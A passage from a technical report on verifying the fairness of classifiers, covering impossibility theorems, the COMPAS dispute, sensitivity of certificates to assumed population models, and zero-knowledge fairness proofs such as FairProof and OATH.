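- people who do not have it receive the same average score in both groups.

The proof takes a few lines. Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of those who do not. If the scores are calibrated, a group's overall average score equals its base rate, so

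(1 − p)x + py = p, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means prediction is perfect. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. This holds whether a program or a person assigns the scores.

The theorem also covers yes-or-no classifiers, because approval and refusal can each be given a score equal to the share of people receiving that decision who have the outcome. Among the people the cautious lender refuses, a third of the men would have repaid but only 18% of the women, so a refusal does not imply the same chance of repayment for both sexes.

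Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, work out what each pair of definitions requires of a score when base rates differ.

| Pair of definitions | When both can hold |
|---|---|
| Equal distribution of scores overall, and equal distribution given the outcome | only if the score says nothing about the outcome |
| Equal distribution of scores given the outcome, and equal meaning of each score | only if prediction is perfect |
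| Equal distribution of scores overall, and equal meaning of each score | never |

For yes-or-no decisions, the first two conditions are demographic parity and equalized odds. Predictive parity is weaker than "equal meaning of each score" because it ignores the applicants who are refused. It can hold together with demographic parity. For example, the lender could approve 200 people of each sex, 160 of whom would repay. The selection rates and predictive values would be equal, but the lender would approve 32% of the reliable men (160 of 500) and 53% of the reliable women (160 of 300).

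Results like these are older than machine learning. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers showed that several definitions of a fair educational or employment test could not all hold at once, as Matsui Smola and Smola note.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The modern debate began in 2016 with COMPAS, a risk score sold by Northpointe. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the following two years. The table uses its counts, which group medium and high scores as "higher risk". A false positive here is a person COMPAS rated as higher risk who was not charged with a new crime.

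| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe both described the table correctly but focused on different measures. ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that the ratings satisfied predictive parity, which the last row roughly supports.

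Chouldechova's equation implies that the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants even if the predictive values and false negative rates had been identical for both groups. The actual ratio was 1.9. Chouldechova calculates that removing the gap while keeping the predictive values equal would have required a false negative rate of around 70% for Black defendants, so COMPAS would have missed most of those who went on to reoffend.

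The base rates are also open to question. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in assembling the data inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates. A more basic problem is that the data record arrests and charges, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch a larger share of offenders from one group, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and in a proof based on those rates, that part would count as a difference between the defendants.

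### Equal rates or equal treatment

Giving each group its own cut-off can equalise error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the effect for a calibrated risk score and base rates of 50% and 30%, the same as in the lending example. Separate cut-offs lower the predictive value for the second group from 68.5% to 53.9% and overall accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%. Two people with the same score can also receive different decisions because they belong to different groups, so the classifier fails an attribute-swap test.

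The altered decision tree in the FairSquare experiments illustrates this conflict. It uses sex as an input, which lets it raise women's selection rate however the other features are distributed but also makes it fail the attribute-swap test. A different tree in Albarghouthi and colleagues' results shows that a classifier can pass both tests.

| Decision tree | Accuracy | Ratio test | Attribute-swap test |
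|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with 16 conditions | 79% | passes in one population model of three | passes |
| Altered version of the same tree | 76% | passes in all three | fails |
| Another tree, with 14 conditions | 71% | passes in all three | passes |

The two tests don't contradict each other the way equalized odds and predictive parity do. In these experiments, passing both lowered accuracy by eight percentage points, leaving a tree hardly more accurate than a program that always predicts a low income.

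Whether the altered tree fails individual fairness also depends on how strictly the verifier defines it. The tree would pass the probabilistic version that FairSquare can express if the tolerance were 0.15, as in the ratio test. A man and a woman who are otherwise identical receive different predictions only if the tree would predict a low income for both and then reverses the woman's prediction, which happens less than 15% of the time.

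### What a verifier can do about the conflict

The simplest remedy is to report several properties. If the population model includes the outcome, a verifier that samples people can estimate selection rates, error rates and predictive values from the same run. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) argues that studies reporting a single measure can hide the trade-off practitioners most need to see. It also cites a test in which resampling hiring data to equalise base rates seemed to achieve parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

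FairSquare lets users join several properties with "and", but a single verdict on the combination could mislead them. If the properties cannot all hold at the given base rates, the verifier will reject every imperfect classifier, so a rejection won't help users judge the one they checked. Reporting a separate result for each property avoids this.

The main theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola states that if two groups' features are distributed differently, even with equal base rates, no finite list of criteria can exclude every disparity. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity in the two groups, and a finite list always leaves other quantities unchecked. However, under the theorem any difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness, even if it has no effect on a decision. Some criterion will fail, but it may be one that nobody has reason to care about.

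A verifier can also prove approximate versions of these definitions. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) uses the term "fairness region" for the set of classifiers that meet three measures within chosen tolerances. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on that work to conclude that developers can keep using measures that are incompatible in theory. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) adjust a trained model's decisions to come as close as possible to demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once. Their solver can certify that the adjustment is optimal.

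Kleinberg and colleagues proved that there is a limit to this. As the tolerances in their three conditions shrink towards zero, the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction. Larger tolerances leave more room, but a classifier can use it in an unwelcome way. Suppose the lender leaves its decisions about women unchanged and makes worse decisions about men, approving 70% of those who would repay and 25% of those who would default:

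| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0 | 0.10 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0 | 0.05 |
| Gap in predictive values | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The lender now passes the ratio test, and the gaps between groups on the other measures are at most 0.11, so a verifier with that tolerance would certify that it meets all three definitions. But no woman is better off, and another 50 reliable men in every 1,000 have lost their loans. A certificate for approximate fairness should therefore give each group's error rates as well as the gaps between them.

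Before verifying anything, a tool could work out which combinations of definitions are possible. *FACT* (2020) writes definitions as linear equations in the numbers of true and false positives and negatives in each group. A set of definitions is compatible if its equations have a common solution, which a computer can check quickly. In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined six common measures and found 12 combinations to which no other measure can be added, seven with two measures and five with three. Even when a combination is arithmetically possible, a lender may not have the data to build a classifier that achieves it.

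Kang and colleagues avoid the conflict by certifying only populations with equal base rates, where demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold.

### Fairness to every possible group

All these results concern groups chosen in advance. Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, ask what happens if a procedure has to be fair to every possible group. Their example is a criminal court, which they call group-fair if all innocent defendants have the same chance of acquittal, and all guilty defendants the same chance of conviction, whatever their group.

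Cangiotti and Loi consider a deterministic court, which always reaches the same verdict on the same facts. Let X be whatever combination of facts leads this court to acquit, which may include irrelevant ones such as a defendant's tone of voice. If the court makes mistakes, some innocent defendants lack X or some guilty ones have it. The court always acquits innocent defendants who have X and convicts those who don't. Cangiotti and Loi count any characteristic other than guilt or innocence as morally arbitrary, so they conclude that the court is unfair to a morally arbitrary group. Only a perfect court, a lottery, or a court that convicts everyone or no one avoids this unfairness.

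One could object that X is not arbitrary if it is good evidence of innocence. Cangiotti and Loi reply that most people would think it unfair to decide cases by sex, even if sex were also correlated with guilt. Their example shows that correlation alone does not make a criterion acceptable, but not that relying on a witness is as bad as relying on sex. Their overall argument mostly restates that an imperfect procedure makes mistakes, since one can always define a group as the people the procedure gets wrong.

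It does not rule out fairness to a short list of groups. In another example from Cangiotti and Loi, a court convicts 75% of guilty defendants and 10% of innocent ones, whether they are men or women. There are 2,000 guilty and 4,000 innocent men, and 500 guilty and 3,500 innocent women. The court satisfies equalized odds for men and women, but 21% of the men it convicts are innocent, compared with 48% of the women. Cangiotti and Loi conclude that a theory of fairness must include separate reasons for protecting some groups and not others. A verifier cannot supply those reasons, so its user has to specify the groups as well as the property.

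### Who chooses the definition

FairSquare takes the specification as given and leaves the choice of fairness definition to the user, which is reasonable. But a tool's examples can influence that choice. Every problem in the main comparison of FairSquare and VeriFair tests an impact ratio. A company that followed these examples would be choosing demographic parity, perhaps without considering the alternatives.

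The theorems rule out some combinations of definitions, and a lack of necessary data can rule out other choices. According to Bargh and colleagues at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, many legal and professional frameworks use demographic parity because it doesn't require reliable outcome data. They recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on demographic parity. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer a definition, since the data that are easiest to obtain may not describe the harm that matters most.

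The law narrows the choice further, since separate cut-offs for men and women can lead to a disparate treatment claim. But several definitions usually remain, and choosing among them means deciding whose misclassification matters more. Chouldechova, who calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", shows that this depends on how the prediction is used. Suppose a higher-risk rating adds a year to a sentence. With ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants who would not reoffend, which is a strong reason to care about false positives. If the rating led to help with housing or treatment instead, the same error rates would give Black defendants more help, and those wrongly rated low risk would have the most reason to complain.

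The choice of definition is therefore mainly ethical, within limits set by law and by the data. If no public body makes it, the company will, and it has a reason to pick a definition its classifier already satisfies. The lender with base rates of 50% and 30% could publish a valid certificate of equalized odds without mentioning that its impact ratio is 0.76.

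## How the assumed population decides the verdict

A proof of group fairness concerns a classifier and a population model together, so changing the population model can reverse the verdict. In the FairSquare experiments, Albarghouthi and colleagues counted a program as fair if its impact ratio was above 0.85. They proved 11 income-prediction programs fair by this test, assuming that people's features are independent of one another. When they replaced that assumption with a Bayesian network based on the same census data, FairSquare proved six of the 11 unfair by the same test.

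| Program | Accuracy | Independent features | First Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 4 conditions | 79% | fair | unfair |
| Tree, 14 conditions | 71% | fair | fair |
| Tree, 16 conditions | 79% | fair | unfair |
| The same tree, altered to favour women | 76% | fair | fair |
| Tree, 44 conditions | 82% | fair | unfair |
| Support vector machine, 3 variables | 79% | fair | unfair |
| Support vector machine, 4 variables | 79% | fair | unfair |
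| The same machine, altered to favour women | 78% | fair | fair |
| Support vector machine, 5 variables | 79% | fair | unfair |
| Neural network, 1 hidden unit | 65% | fair | fair |
| Neural network, 2 hidden units | 67% | fair | fair |

None of the decision trees except the altered one used sex, so the others were certain to pass when the features were assumed to be independent. A proof under that assumption confirms only that a program does not use sex.

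The six programs whose verdicts changed from fair to unfair are also the most accurate. Far more men than women in these data have high incomes, so a program that predicts income well will usually predict a high income more often for men. Assuming independence removes the link between sex and the features that predict income, so the assumption is most misleading for the most accurate programs, which a company would most want to use.

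VeriFair reached a verdict on every problem, and those verdicts also depended on the assumed population. Bastani and colleagues found all 13 programs fair when the features were assumed to be independent, but seven of them unfair under each of the two Bayesian networks. Justicia's insurance tree looks either perfectly fair or very unfair, depending on whether fitness and income are assumed to vary with age.

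### One number in the hiring example

A small change in the assumed population can change the verdict on FairSquare's hiring rule. The rule hires anyone who went to a top-five college or whose years of experience minus college rank exceeds −5. In the population program, the two groups differ only in that the program adds 5 places to the college rank of minority applicants. The table shows the results for other gaps.

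| Assumed gap in college rank | Majority's selection rate | Minority's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 places | 0.186 | 0.186 | 1.00 |
| 1 place | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.88 |
| 2 places | 0.186 | 0.142 | 0.76 |
| 5 places | 0.186 | 0.090 | 0.48 |

The ratio falls to 0.8 at a gap of about 1.7 places. With the threshold of 0.9 in the original example, a gap of 0.8 places is enough for the model to fail. Both gaps are small compared with the standard deviation of 10 places within each group.

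Someone would have to estimate this gap from data. With 100 people per group, an estimate of 1 place would have a 95% confidence interval of about −1.8 to 3.8 places, which corresponds to impact ratios from about 1.2 down to 0.6. Estimating the gap to within half a place would take about 3,000 people per group.

Even if the average of each feature is correct, the ratio also depends on how the features are related. The population program draws rank and experience independently. With a gap of 1.5 places, this gives a ratio of 0.82. If people from lower-ranked colleges tended to have more experience, with a correlation of 0.5, the ratio would be 0.74. With an equally strong tendency in the opposite direction, it would be 0.86. Each feature has the same average and spread in all three populations, so checking one feature at a time would not distinguish them.

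### How far a certificate can be off

Suppose a verifier certifies a selection rate of a for the minority and b for the majority. Let d be the largest error that the population model makes, within either group, about the probability of any event. (Statisticians call this the total variation distance between the assumed and the true distribution.) Being selected by the classifier is one such event, so each true selection rate is within d of the certified one. The true impact ratio can therefore be as low as

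(a − d) / (b + d)

and as high as (a + d) / (b − d).

With rates of 0.18 and 0.20, the certified ratio is 0.90. If d is 0.02, the true ratio may be anywhere from 0.73 to 1.11. In the hiring example, misjudging a group's average college rank by half a place is an error of about this size.

The same error matters less if the classifier selects most people. All three classifiers in the next table have a certified ratio of 0.90. The last column gives (a − 0.8b) / 1.8, the largest d for which the true ratio is certain to be at least 0.8.

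| Certified selection rates | Lowest possible ratio if d is 0.02 | Largest d that guarantees a ratio of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 and 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 0.18 and 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.011 |
| 0.018 and 0.020 | 0 | 0.0011 |

For a job that one applicant in 50 gets, the population model would have to be accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point.

This is a worst case, because an error affects the ratio only if it changes how many people fall on each side of the classifier's cut-off. Errors about features that have no bearing on the decision leave the ratio unchanged. In the hiring example, moving the gap from 0 to 1 place changes the minority's distribution by 0.04 but lowers the minority's selection rate by only 0.023.

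VeriFair's error probability covers only sampling error, not d. If d is one or two percentage points, an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰ is hardly more useful than one of 10⁻⁵.

Changing the assumed population reversed the verdict on the neural network with three inputs from the FairSquare problems. VeriFair correctly found it fair under both Bayesian networks as given, but these include people with negative ages. When Boetius and colleagues restricted the features to realistic ranges in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), another version of their paper, they found the neural network unfair under both.

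### Measuring the error

The size of d is hard to determine. *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* (2024) describes a typical check. The researchers trained a generator on each of three datasets, drew a million artificial people from each generator, and compared their distributions with the real ones. The correlations were at least 0.88, and most were well above 0.90, which gave the researchers confidence in the generators.

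But d can be large even when the correlation is high. Suppose four types of people make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a population, and the model assigns them shares of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. The correlation between the two sets of shares is 0.94, but d is 0.10. With that error, a certificate based on selection rates of 0.18 and 0.20 would guarantee a ratio of only 0.27.

Boetius and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to 102,621 census records. They compared the network with the data, first on each feature separately and then on the correlations between features, and found a reasonably good match. Nobody could check the share of every type of person this way, because the eight features allow 2.4 billion combinations.

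Results can also depend on the method of estimation, especially where the groups hardly overlap. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) examines this for models that output a number instead of a yes or no. One common measure averages the estimated odds that a record belongs to one group rather than the other, given the model's output. The odds are 99 if the estimated probability is 0.99 and 999 if it is 0.999, so tiny changes in the estimates for a few records can change the average greatly. On data about crime in US communities, the measure was 79.78, whereas identical outputs for both groups would give about 1.

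### Old data and the wrong people

Researchers usually take their populations from a few public datasets. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) lists when and where each was collected. The five datasets in the table all appear in tests of the tools covered so far.

| Dataset | Records | Collected | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 1973–1975 | Germany |
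| Law School | 20,798 | 1991 | United States |
| Adult (census incomes) | 48,842 | 1994 | United States |
| Ricci (firefighters' promotions) | 118 | 2003 | United States |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 7,214 | 2013–2014 | United States |

Old data are good enough to show that a verifier works, but they are weak evidence about people who apply for a loan or a job now. Even the $50,000 threshold for "high income" in the Adult data is out of date. That income in 1994 had about the purchasing power of $110,000 today, so earning it was less common then than it is now.

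*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes Adult, COMPAS and German credit because it considers them a de facto benchmark, though it acknowledges their problems. It also includes three tasks from New Adult, which Ding and colleagues introduced to replace Adult's census data. The new data cover several years and every US state, so researchers can test whether a result from one year or state holds in another. Researchers probably still use the old datasets out of habit, since a new tool is easier to compare with earlier ones on the same data.

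Researchers also remove incomplete records before they use a dataset. According to Le Quy and colleagues, this reduces the Adult data by 7% and a dataset on diabetes patients by more than half, from 101,766 records to 45,715. If the people with incomplete records differ from the rest, a population model fitted to the remaining data will misrepresent them.

Recent data can still describe the wrong people. The census records that Boetius and colleagues used include only people over 16 who earned at least $100 in the year and usually worked at least an hour a week. These limits make sense for predicting income, but they exclude most people out of work, who are especially likely to apply for jobs.

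People also decide whether to apply. Suppose candidates in the hiring example, with the original gap of 5 places, have some idea of their chances and apply only if their experience minus college rank is more than −10. The employer then hires 57% of majority applicants and 48% of minority applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.85. In the whole population, the ratio is 0.48. A verifier could prove both figures. Which one matters depends on why people did not apply, which a population model cannot show. If they stayed away because the job really requires the experience, the applicants are a reasonable population to use. If they had heard that the employer rejects people like them, the ratio among applicants is higher partly because of the unfairness itself.

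### Wrong outcomes and wrong groups

A dataset's labels are its recorded outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid. Errors in the labels can make a verdict on equalized odds wrong even if the population model describes everyone's features correctly.

The bank with 100 male and 100 female applicants satisfies equalized odds exactly, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% for both sexes. Suppose its records wrongly list a quarter of the women who would repay as defaulters. In these records, the women's true positive rate is still 80%, but their false positive rate is 29%, because eight women who received loans and would repay them are listed as defaulters. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.05 would reject the classifier for being too lenient towards women. If the bank then tightened its criteria for women, the classifier would become unfair to them.

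The opposite mistake, certifying an unfair classifier, is worse. A classifier that matched the faulty records perfectly would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% for both sexes, so it would receive a certificate for equalized odds with zero tolerance. Yet it would refuse a quarter of the women who would repay. No verifier could detect this from the records, and a larger sample with the same fault would not help.

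Some datasets have no suitable label. Albarghouthi and colleagues also tested a version of their property that compared only qualified men and women, and they counted everyone aged 18 or over as qualified. A certificate based on that definition would be of little use to an employer.

Records of group membership can also be wrong. Suppose the bank guesses applicants' sex from their first names and is wrong about 10% of each sex. The recorded selection rates change from 56% for men and 44% for women to about 55% and 45%. The impact ratio rises from 0.79 to 0.82, so the bank now passes the 0.8 test. Errors unrelated to the decision always make two groups look more alike, which favours the company.

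Applicants may also withhold information. *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns* (Choi, Farnadi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the search for cases where disclosing a protected attribute changes a person's chances. Its small example has one protected attribute and two other features. Disclosing the attribute changes the probability of a favourable decision by at most 0.11 if neither other feature is disclosed and by at most 0.17 if both are. If only one is disclosed, the change can be 0.225. With a tolerance of 0.2, the classifier would pass if everyone answered every question, but not if some people left one blank.

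### Small groups and changing behaviour

There is often too little data on small groups to support a population model. Choi and colleagues found that the strongest pattern in a classifier trained on the COMPAS data changed a person's probability of a favourable decision by 0.42. It affected white married women over 30 with a particular legal status, who made up 0.02% of the modelled population, or one or two women in a dataset of about 7,000 people. A verifier can calculate the 0.42 exactly, but the figure comes almost entirely from the model's assumptions about how features combine, because the data include so few such women to check it against. A weaker pattern changed the probability by 0.19 for married people over 30, who made up 3.3% of the modelled population.

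Leaving small groups out of the analysis can hide unfair effects. *FairTest* (2015), which describes a tool for finding such effects in data-driven applications, argues that testing the whole population is insufficient because strong effects may occur only in certain subsets of users. The subsets where a disparity is hardest to see are often those where the population model is least reliable. Even for a group of ordinary size, estimating a selection rate of 18% to within two percentage points takes about 1,400 people.

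A classifier can also change the population it is applied to. Suppose the gap in college rank is 1 place, so the hiring rule has an impact ratio of 0.88. If majority applicants learn from friends at the company how the rule works, and each claims one more year of experience, the employer hires 21% of them instead of 19%, and the ratio falls to 0.77. If all applicants claimed the extra year, the ratio would stay at 0.88. The certificate therefore depends on who finds out about the rule, which data collected before the rule was introduced cannot show.

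### Who should write the population model

Albarghouthi and colleagues suggested official population models, which would stop companies from choosing a convenient one. If the evidence is compatible with a gap of 1 or 2 places, an employer who is free to choose the model will assume 1 and pass the 0.8 test. But if the official gap is wrong, every certificate in the industry will have the same error. Companies could also adjust their classifiers until they passed under the published model, which would make the certificates less informative about any other population.

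Researchers disagree about how much work a population model requires. Bastani and colleagues write that one can easily be obtained by fitting a statistical model to data. Boetius and colleagues fitted theirs to their networks' training data, but they warn against doing this in practice and recommend that experts in the field construct the distribution carefully. Their advice seems sound, because if a dataset underrepresents some people, a classifier trained on it will probably serve them badly, and a population model fitted to the same dataset will give them too little weight to reveal the problem.

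Boetius and colleagues also suggest that an auditor could try to design a population in which the classifier is unfair. This would counteract a company's incentive to choose a favourable population, and if the auditor kept the design secret, companies could not tune their classifiers to it. The auditor would need limits on this choice, however, because nearly every useful rule fails in some imaginable population, just as the hiring rule fails if the gap is large enough.

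### Testing the assumptions

A sensitivity analysis shows how wrong the population model can be before the verdict changes, which a certificate alone does not show. FairSquare proved that the revised hiring rule, which multiplies experience by five, has an impact ratio above 0.9 when the assumed gap is 5 places. The rule would fail only if the gap exceeded about 9 places. By contrast, if an employer had certified the original rule with an assumed gap of half a place, an error of a third of a place would have been enough to reverse the verdict.

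The analysis also turns vague doubts about the population model into a question that someone can answer. Few people could say whether d is less than 0.011, but an expert on education might well know whether the gap in college rank could exceed 9 places. However, because the analysis varies one number at a time, it misses errors in how features are related, such as the correlation between rank and experience. Certificates that cover a range of populations avoid this problem but give weaker guarantees.

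Research on training gives some idea of how accurate such assumptions need to be. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) describes a method that prepares a classifier for a future population in which the correlation between group and outcome has changed. The user has to specify the new correlation. In a test on the COMPAS data, the true correlation fell to 60% of its level in the training data, and the researchers tried guesses from 10% to 70%. The method produced a fairer classifier than ordinary fair training when the guess was above 30%. A rough guess was therefore enough to improve fairness, but proving that a classifier meets a fixed threshold may require a much more accurate guess.

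The most direct remedy is to run the classifier on a fresh sample of recent applicants. With 1,400 from each group, an employer could check whether certified selection rates of 0.18 and 0.20 are right to within about two percentage points. If they are, the true impact ratio is between 0.73 and 1.11. But if the sample's selection rates are also 0.18 and 0.20, the sample alone gives a narrower range, from about 0.77 to 1.05 with 95% confidence, so the proof adds nothing for that classifier and those applicants.

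A proof is more useful when no such sample exists, for instance before an employer has advertised a new kind of job. It can also save work when a company retrains its classifier every month, because the company can reuse one carefully tested population model for every version, whereas it would have to run the sample through each new classifier.

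## Whether the certified model is the one that decides

A certificate does not protect an applicant if a different classifier made the decision. Outsiders usually cannot compare the certified classifier with the one in use, because companies keep their classifiers secret so that competitors cannot copy them. The training data also often contain personal information that the company is not allowed to publish. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) says that the public therefore needs to know, without seeing the model, that the company uses the same certified model for everyone, a property it calls "model uniformity".

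Cryptography offers a way to do this. An early example, *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020), presented an interactive test that certifies how fair a trained model is while preserving privacy. Later systems mostly combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

To commit to a classifier, a company adds a long random number to the classifier's file, computes a short string from the two, and publishes the string as its commitment. The string reveals nothing about the classifier, and the company cannot feasibly find another classifier that produces the same string. If it later changes even one weight, the new classifier no longer matches the commitment.

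A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. He holds them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. She says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know what colour either ball is.

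For a classifier, the statement might be that the committed model, applied to 10,000 given records, has selection rates that differ by at most 0.05. The company and the auditor write this as a long calculation of simple steps, and the proof shows that the company carried out every step correctly. As with VeriFair, a false statement could pass, but only with a tiny probability. The method works in principle for any statement that a computer can check quickly once it has the secret information, but a proof can take thousands of times as long as the calculation itself.

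### From the audit to one decision

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, use the example of an insurance company that decides claims with a secret model. A fairness certificate for such a model could work as follows:

1. The company trains its classifier and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The auditor draws a set of test records and sends them to the company.
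3. The company proves in zero knowledge that the committed classifier meets the fairness threshold on those records.
4. The auditor checks the proof and signs the commitment.
5. A customer submits a claim. The company returns its decision with another zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed classifier gives this output for this claim.
6. The customer's software checks that proof against the signed commitment.

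Neither the auditor nor the customer sees the classifier. If the company retrains it, the proofs in step 5 no longer match the signed commitment, so the company needs a new audit. The proof covers only the classifier's output, so it cannot show whether an employee later overruled the decision or whether the information in the claim was correct.

Step 5 often takes the most computing time because the company has to repeat it for every customer. *OATH*, by Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), gives a time of about nine minutes per decision for a large image-recognition network, even with a highly optimised method. *FairZK*, by Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), cites 15 minutes per answer for a language model with 13 billion parameters.

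### Confidential-PROFITT: proving fair training

*Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi et al., 2023) certifies how a company trained its classifier. Its training algorithm for decision trees limits unfairness as the tree grows. The company commits to the tree and its training data, then proves that the paths of the training records through the tree stay within set fairness limits. In tests on four datasets, including the census and COMPAS data, certification took less than two minutes for either demographic parity or equalized odds. The method also works for groups of trees.

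One reason *Confidential-PROFITT* gives for certifying training is that ordinary audits are too sensitive to the choice of test sample. But the certificate depends on the company's own training data, and the auditor has to assume that the company committed to the real data. The certificate also doesn't cover individual decisions, each of which would need a separate proof from the company.

This system requires the company and the auditor to exchange messages. *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* (2024) removes the exchange, so the company can produce one proof that anyone can check.

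### FairProof: a certificate for each person

FairProof certifies individual fairness for one customer at a time. It reports a distance, and everyone whose features are within that distance of the customer's receives the same decision, whatever their protected attributes.

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score more than 10 points, where the score is 3 × income + 4 × savings, plus 1 point for men, with income and savings on standardised scales. A woman with an income of 2 and savings of 2 scores 14. Her distance from the cut-off is (14 − 10)/√(3² + 4²) = 0.8. A man with the same income and savings would score 15, and his distance would be 1. The certificate gives the smaller distance, 0.8, so anyone of either sex whose income and savings lie within 0.8 of hers also gets the loan.

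The neural networks that FairProof handles apply one such linear rule in each region. The program starts in the customer's region and works outwards, nearest border first, until it reaches a border where the decision changes. To reduce the computation needed for the proof, it measures the distance to the whole plane that contains each border instead of to the border itself. The distance to the plane is never greater than the distance to the border, so the certificate may understate how fair the network is to that customer but never overstates it.

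The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of at most eight units each. For German credit data, a certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes to produce on one processor, and its size was 43.5 kilobytes. Customers can check it in seconds. Yadav and colleagues say the method may not be practical for very large models, because the number of borders to examine can be huge.

They also tested whether the certificates distinguish fair networks from unfair ones. They used overfitted networks to stand in for unfair ones, because earlier research had linked overfitting to unfairness. The overfitted networks got smaller distances. But an overfitted network reacts more strongly to small changes in any feature, so the result doesn't show that sex or another protected attribute had more influence on its decisions.

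### OATH: checking a sample of decisions

OATH avoids the cost of a zero-knowledge proof for every customer by checking a random sample of decisions later. It has three phases:

- **Certification.** The company sets a separate cut-off for each group and proves that the committed classifier is fair on a calibration dataset. This took 157 seconds for 45,222 census records.
- **Decisions.** The company signs each decision, and the customer's software sends the auditor a commitment to the application and the result. This takes about 0.2 seconds and reveals neither to the auditor.
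- **Audit.** The company proves that the gap between the groups across all its decisions is within the permitted limit. For a random sample from each group, it also proves that the committed classifier made the decision and that the record matches the customer's commitment.

Let g be the difference between the gap the company reports and the gap the committed classifier would have produced. If the auditor checks n decisions from each group, the chance of detecting the discrepancy is at least

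1 − (1 − g/2)ⁿ.

The table shows the largest possible chance of missing it.

| Decisions checked in each group | g = 0.01 | g = 0.005 | g = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 8% | 29% |
| 3,800 | 5 in a billion | 7 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

The number of checks does not depend on how many customers the company has. With 3,800 checks in each group, the audit took about 85 minutes on a laptop for logistic regression, or 0.005 seconds per decision when spread over a million decisions. Larger models take longer. Franzese and colleagues estimate 9.7 seconds per decision for a network with 42.5 million parameters.

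The audit verifies the group figures more reliably than it verifies any one customer's decision. If the auditor checks 7,600 decisions out of a million, a particular customer's decision has less than a 1% chance of being checked. The guarantee also requires that customers describe themselves truthfully and that the company, the auditor and the customers do not collude. The auditor learns how many customers belong to each group, but nothing else about them.

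| | Confidential-PROFITT | FairProof | OATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | demographic parity or equalized odds on the training data | individual fairness near one customer | four group definitions, including demographic parity and equalized odds |
| Models | decision trees and groups of trees | very small neural networks | any classifier that produces a score |
| Cost | under 2 minutes per certificate | about 1 to 4 minutes per customer | 0.2 seconds per customer, plus 85 minutes per audit for logistic regression |
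| Checked after deployment | nothing | every decision | the gap across all decisions, and a random sample of individual ones |

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), a version of OATH, emphasises the last row. Certificates based on a fixed dataset cannot guarantee fairness after a distribution shift, whereas OATH measures fairness on the people who apply. But like other forms of monitoring, it can find a problem only after the company has made the decisions.

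### Larger models without test records

Zhang and colleagues' system, FairZK, certifies a classifier from its weights and summary information about the population, without running it on anyone's records. The summaries give how much the average of each feature differs between the groups and how far individual values can lie from those averages. FairZK uses them to calculate an upper limit on the gap between the groups' average outputs, and the company proves that calculation in zero knowledge. This took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OATH would need about 343,000 seconds, or four days, for a network with 62,000 parameters.

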